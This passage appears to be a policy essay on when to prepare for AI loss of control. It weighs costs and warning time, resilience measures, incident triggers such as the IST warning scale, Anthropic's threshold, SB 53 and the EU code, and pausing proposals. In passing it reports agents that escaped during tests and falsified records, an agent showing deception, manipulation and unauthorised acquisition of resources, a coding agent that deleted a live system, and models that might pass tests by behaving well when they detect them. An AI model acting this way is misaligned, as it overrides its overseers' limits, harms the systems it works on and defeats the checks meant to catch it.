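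Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. In this example, a 5% chance justifies the preparations only if the harm exceeds $160 billion. The worst case would do far more harm than that, but many bounded losses of control would not.

The answer also depends on how much warning people get. Suppose they could count on a year's warning and did nothing until it came. They would keep their $2 billion if it never came. Waiting would be worth about $1.8 billion over the three years, roughly as much as starting now. With only six months' warning, waiting would be worth about $0.8 billion. So two people who agree about how likely the danger is can still reasonably disagree about when to start, if one expects clear signs well in advance and the other does not.

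The example counts only the first three years. People who started now would be fully protected after that, so the example somewhat understates the value of starting early.

### Reasons to wait

A false alarm wastes money and may also lead people to ignore the next one. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei now considers that letter premature. The models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

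Still, only three and a half years passed between that letter and Amodei's own call to slow down. If preparations take three years, early 2023 was about the right time to begin them, even if it was too early to stop training any models.

Some experts think the alarm is not yet justified. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets more media attention than its likelihood warrants. He expects shortages of computing power and good data to hold AI back, and has not seen a compelling account of how a model could improve itself beyond human control. His argument about shortages has been weaker since November, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. His doubt about self-improvement is fair, since the later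 steps of the best-known scenarios are still conjecture.

Das is more worried that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. He may be right, and a government that devotes its limited staff and attention to rogue agents has less left for preventing such an attack, or for dealing with the fraud and criminal hacking that people already commit with AI. This is a good argument against spending everything on loss of control, but some spending is easier to justify because the sums in question are small compared with what companies spend on building AI.

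Rules written in advance can also entrench large companies, which can afford more lawyers than start-ups. California's SB 53 tries to avoid this by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups say such cut-offs don't spare them the cost of compliance, according to the legal site Lawfare. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote this summer that it is dangerous to believe people can be kept safe from AI only if very few hold power over it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Meta would lose from rules that favoured its rivals, and those rivals might gain, so both sides have an interest in how the danger is judged.

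People who start early may also prepare for the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that caused the incidents of 2026. Lawmakers were able to add them during the negotiations because the law was still a draft. A signed treaty or a finished factory would have been harder to change.

### Preparations that help either way

One response to these objections is to choose preparations that are useful even if AI never escapes anyone's control. A hospital that practises working without its computers is better prepared for a power cut, a criminal attack and a faulty AI model. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this sort of resilience to restrictions on AI. In the worked example, if the $2 billion of preparations also prevented $1.5 billion in losses from ordinary outages and thefts, their net cost would be $0.5 billion, and they would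 be worthwhile at any chance above 2% instead of 8%.

Resilience is a good place to start because its value depends least on whose forecast is right. It also addresses the worry about present harms, since backups and repaired software protect people from criminals today. But it does little about a rogue deployment hidden inside an AI company, where agents could influence the next model even if every hospital had working backups. Resilience also takes years to build. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested after the Hugging Face attack that AI development might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

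### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities change quickly, while good evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may have advanced so far that the measures come too late.

People can use the dilemma to excuse whichever choice they already prefer, because it does not favour either by itself. It does suggest spending money on better evidence, because earlier warnings make waiting less dangerous. In the worked example, lengthening the warning from six months to a year more than doubles the value of waiting.

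*Signals in the Noise* proposes an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, that would look for signs of trouble in public and semi-public records. It notes that safety work focuses on testing models before release, although problems can also arise once they are in use. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business tried to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. A British project has already found hundreds of incidents by collecting conversations users posted online.

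Some of this evidence may become harder to get. When an agent relies on a model in the cloud, its requests pass through one of a small number of companies, which could notice unusual traffic. If people run more agents entirely on their own machines, outsiders will see much less. Monitoring should therefore start before that happens, although, according to the same paper, public records alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

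Governments and companies can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. This saves them from arguing about it during a crisis, when they will be under the most pressure to find the evidence unconvincing.

### Four proposed triggers

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale runs from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. It tracks seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only resembled the right one in training, and drift in behaviour. At Level 1, these signs appear only in research. Isolated incidents in real use justify Level 2, and consistent patterns across several uses justify Level 3.

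Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who designed the scale, declined in February to say which level applied. In August the Institute for Security and Technology rated that summer's incidents at Level 2, which looks low by the scale's own criteria. The grounds for Level 3 include two signs in one system, and those for Level 4 include three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute itself found three signs in the British incident: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The Level 4 criteria also include widespread incidents in real use, which these were not, and it is unclear whether a case must meet every criterion. The scale also doesn't require anyone to act when the level rises. If the same events can be rated either Level 2 or Level 4, the scale is useful for discussion but not yet as a trigger for action.

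Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress measures the pace of research, which could change before any system misbehaves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to this. The second is for Anthropic to see or expect two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely.

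Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected to happen. It makes sense to count expectations because test scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

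Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy is to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

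SB 53's reporting rules depend mainly on harm. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack, the most serious incident so far, hurt nobody, so it probably did not meet the first definition. Whether it met the second is debatable, since the agents falsified records during a test of hacking, not of deception. The attack could therefore fall outside the law, even though the law covers loss of control. Even before any incident, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

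The EU's code of practice has companies define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and report serious incidents. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. It is unclear whether these duties cover the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the AI Act exempts research.

| Trigger | What it measures | Have events tripped it? | What follows |
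|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology's levels | Warning signs in research and real use | Level 2, or higher on another reading | Nothing compulsory |
| Anthropic's threshold | Pace of progress due to AI | Yes, by the company's own forecast | More monitoring and reporting |
| SB 53 | Injury, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Probably not, but arguable | A report to the state |
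| EU code of practice | Companies' own risk levels, and serious incidents | In dispute | A report, and possibly an investigation |

A trigger is most useful if it comes at least L years before the danger. A duty to report injuries comes too late for that, although it may prevent a second accident. Anthropic's threshold comes earliest, but the company itself defines it, decides when it has been met and chooses how to respond. A better arrangement would give outside evaluators the company's forecasts and let them decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

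### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the programmer Willison (2026). As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools would include ways for companies and countries to check that others were keeping to an agreement.

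The lead-time argument also applies to slowing down. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that unless people lay the groundwork in advance, they will either be unable to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. OpenAI endorsed the aim too, but placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future", which is easy for a company to accept because it commits nobody to a date.

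According to the letter, competition makes it hard for companies to slow down. Each might prefer that they all go slower, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, is meant to address this by linking pauses to test results. When one company's model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that company pauses the relevant research, other developers hear about it and pause theirs, and they all resume only after meeting safety conditions. In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. It also relies on the tests, and a dangerous model might pass them by behaving well when it detects signs of a test.

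### What Anthropic's six weeks buy

In November Anthropic became the first of these companies to announce its own delay of this kind. According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

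In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project gives a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the nominal delay. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland suspects that his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

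The estimate is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down. It does not show that the delay was useless, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training began. Six weeks of good security work could matter more than slowing AI by three days. Outsiders can judge this only if Anthropic explains what it improved.

Waiting periods do better in the same model. During one, a company may not use a new AI model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

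| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout. Even the longest delay in the table is much shorter than the three years in the worked example.

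Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. By Amodei's own figures, American companies rarely lead by more than 6 to 12 months, so slowing down until China caught up would gain a year at most. Lifland therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

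In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Instead, he wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on AI that improves AI. The dispute is largely about how much time alignment needs (L). If it needs another year or two of careful work, a modest slowdown may be enough, but if it needs ten, only an international agreement could provide the time.

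In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that is still "woefully inadequate", and that it encourages others to race too. In October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he took the company's filing for investors to mean that it would not slow down alone and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. The November delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down alone, but that business plan still gives it a strong reason to keep any delay short.

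### What governments have done

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful if agents that escaped in one country attacked computers in the other. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it explicitly covers unreleased models.

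The EU already has a law to enforce. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it plans formal investigations that could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December.

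Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers companies' internal research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The argument for applying it is that the companies may have failed to assess risks during that research. If the Act's research exemption rules this out, the EU will have spent five years preparing a law that does not cover internal research, where the worst incidents have happened. Even then, an investigation could show lawmakers what to change.

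Britain is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. An agreement that included both the United States and China could address the competition that makes companies and countries reluctant to slow down alone. But Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Britain can make companies report incidents and test whether its hospitals can work without AI before the G20 agrees on anything. Waiting for the compact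 before legislating would delay a British law by as long as the negotiations take, on top of the time the law itself would need to take effect.
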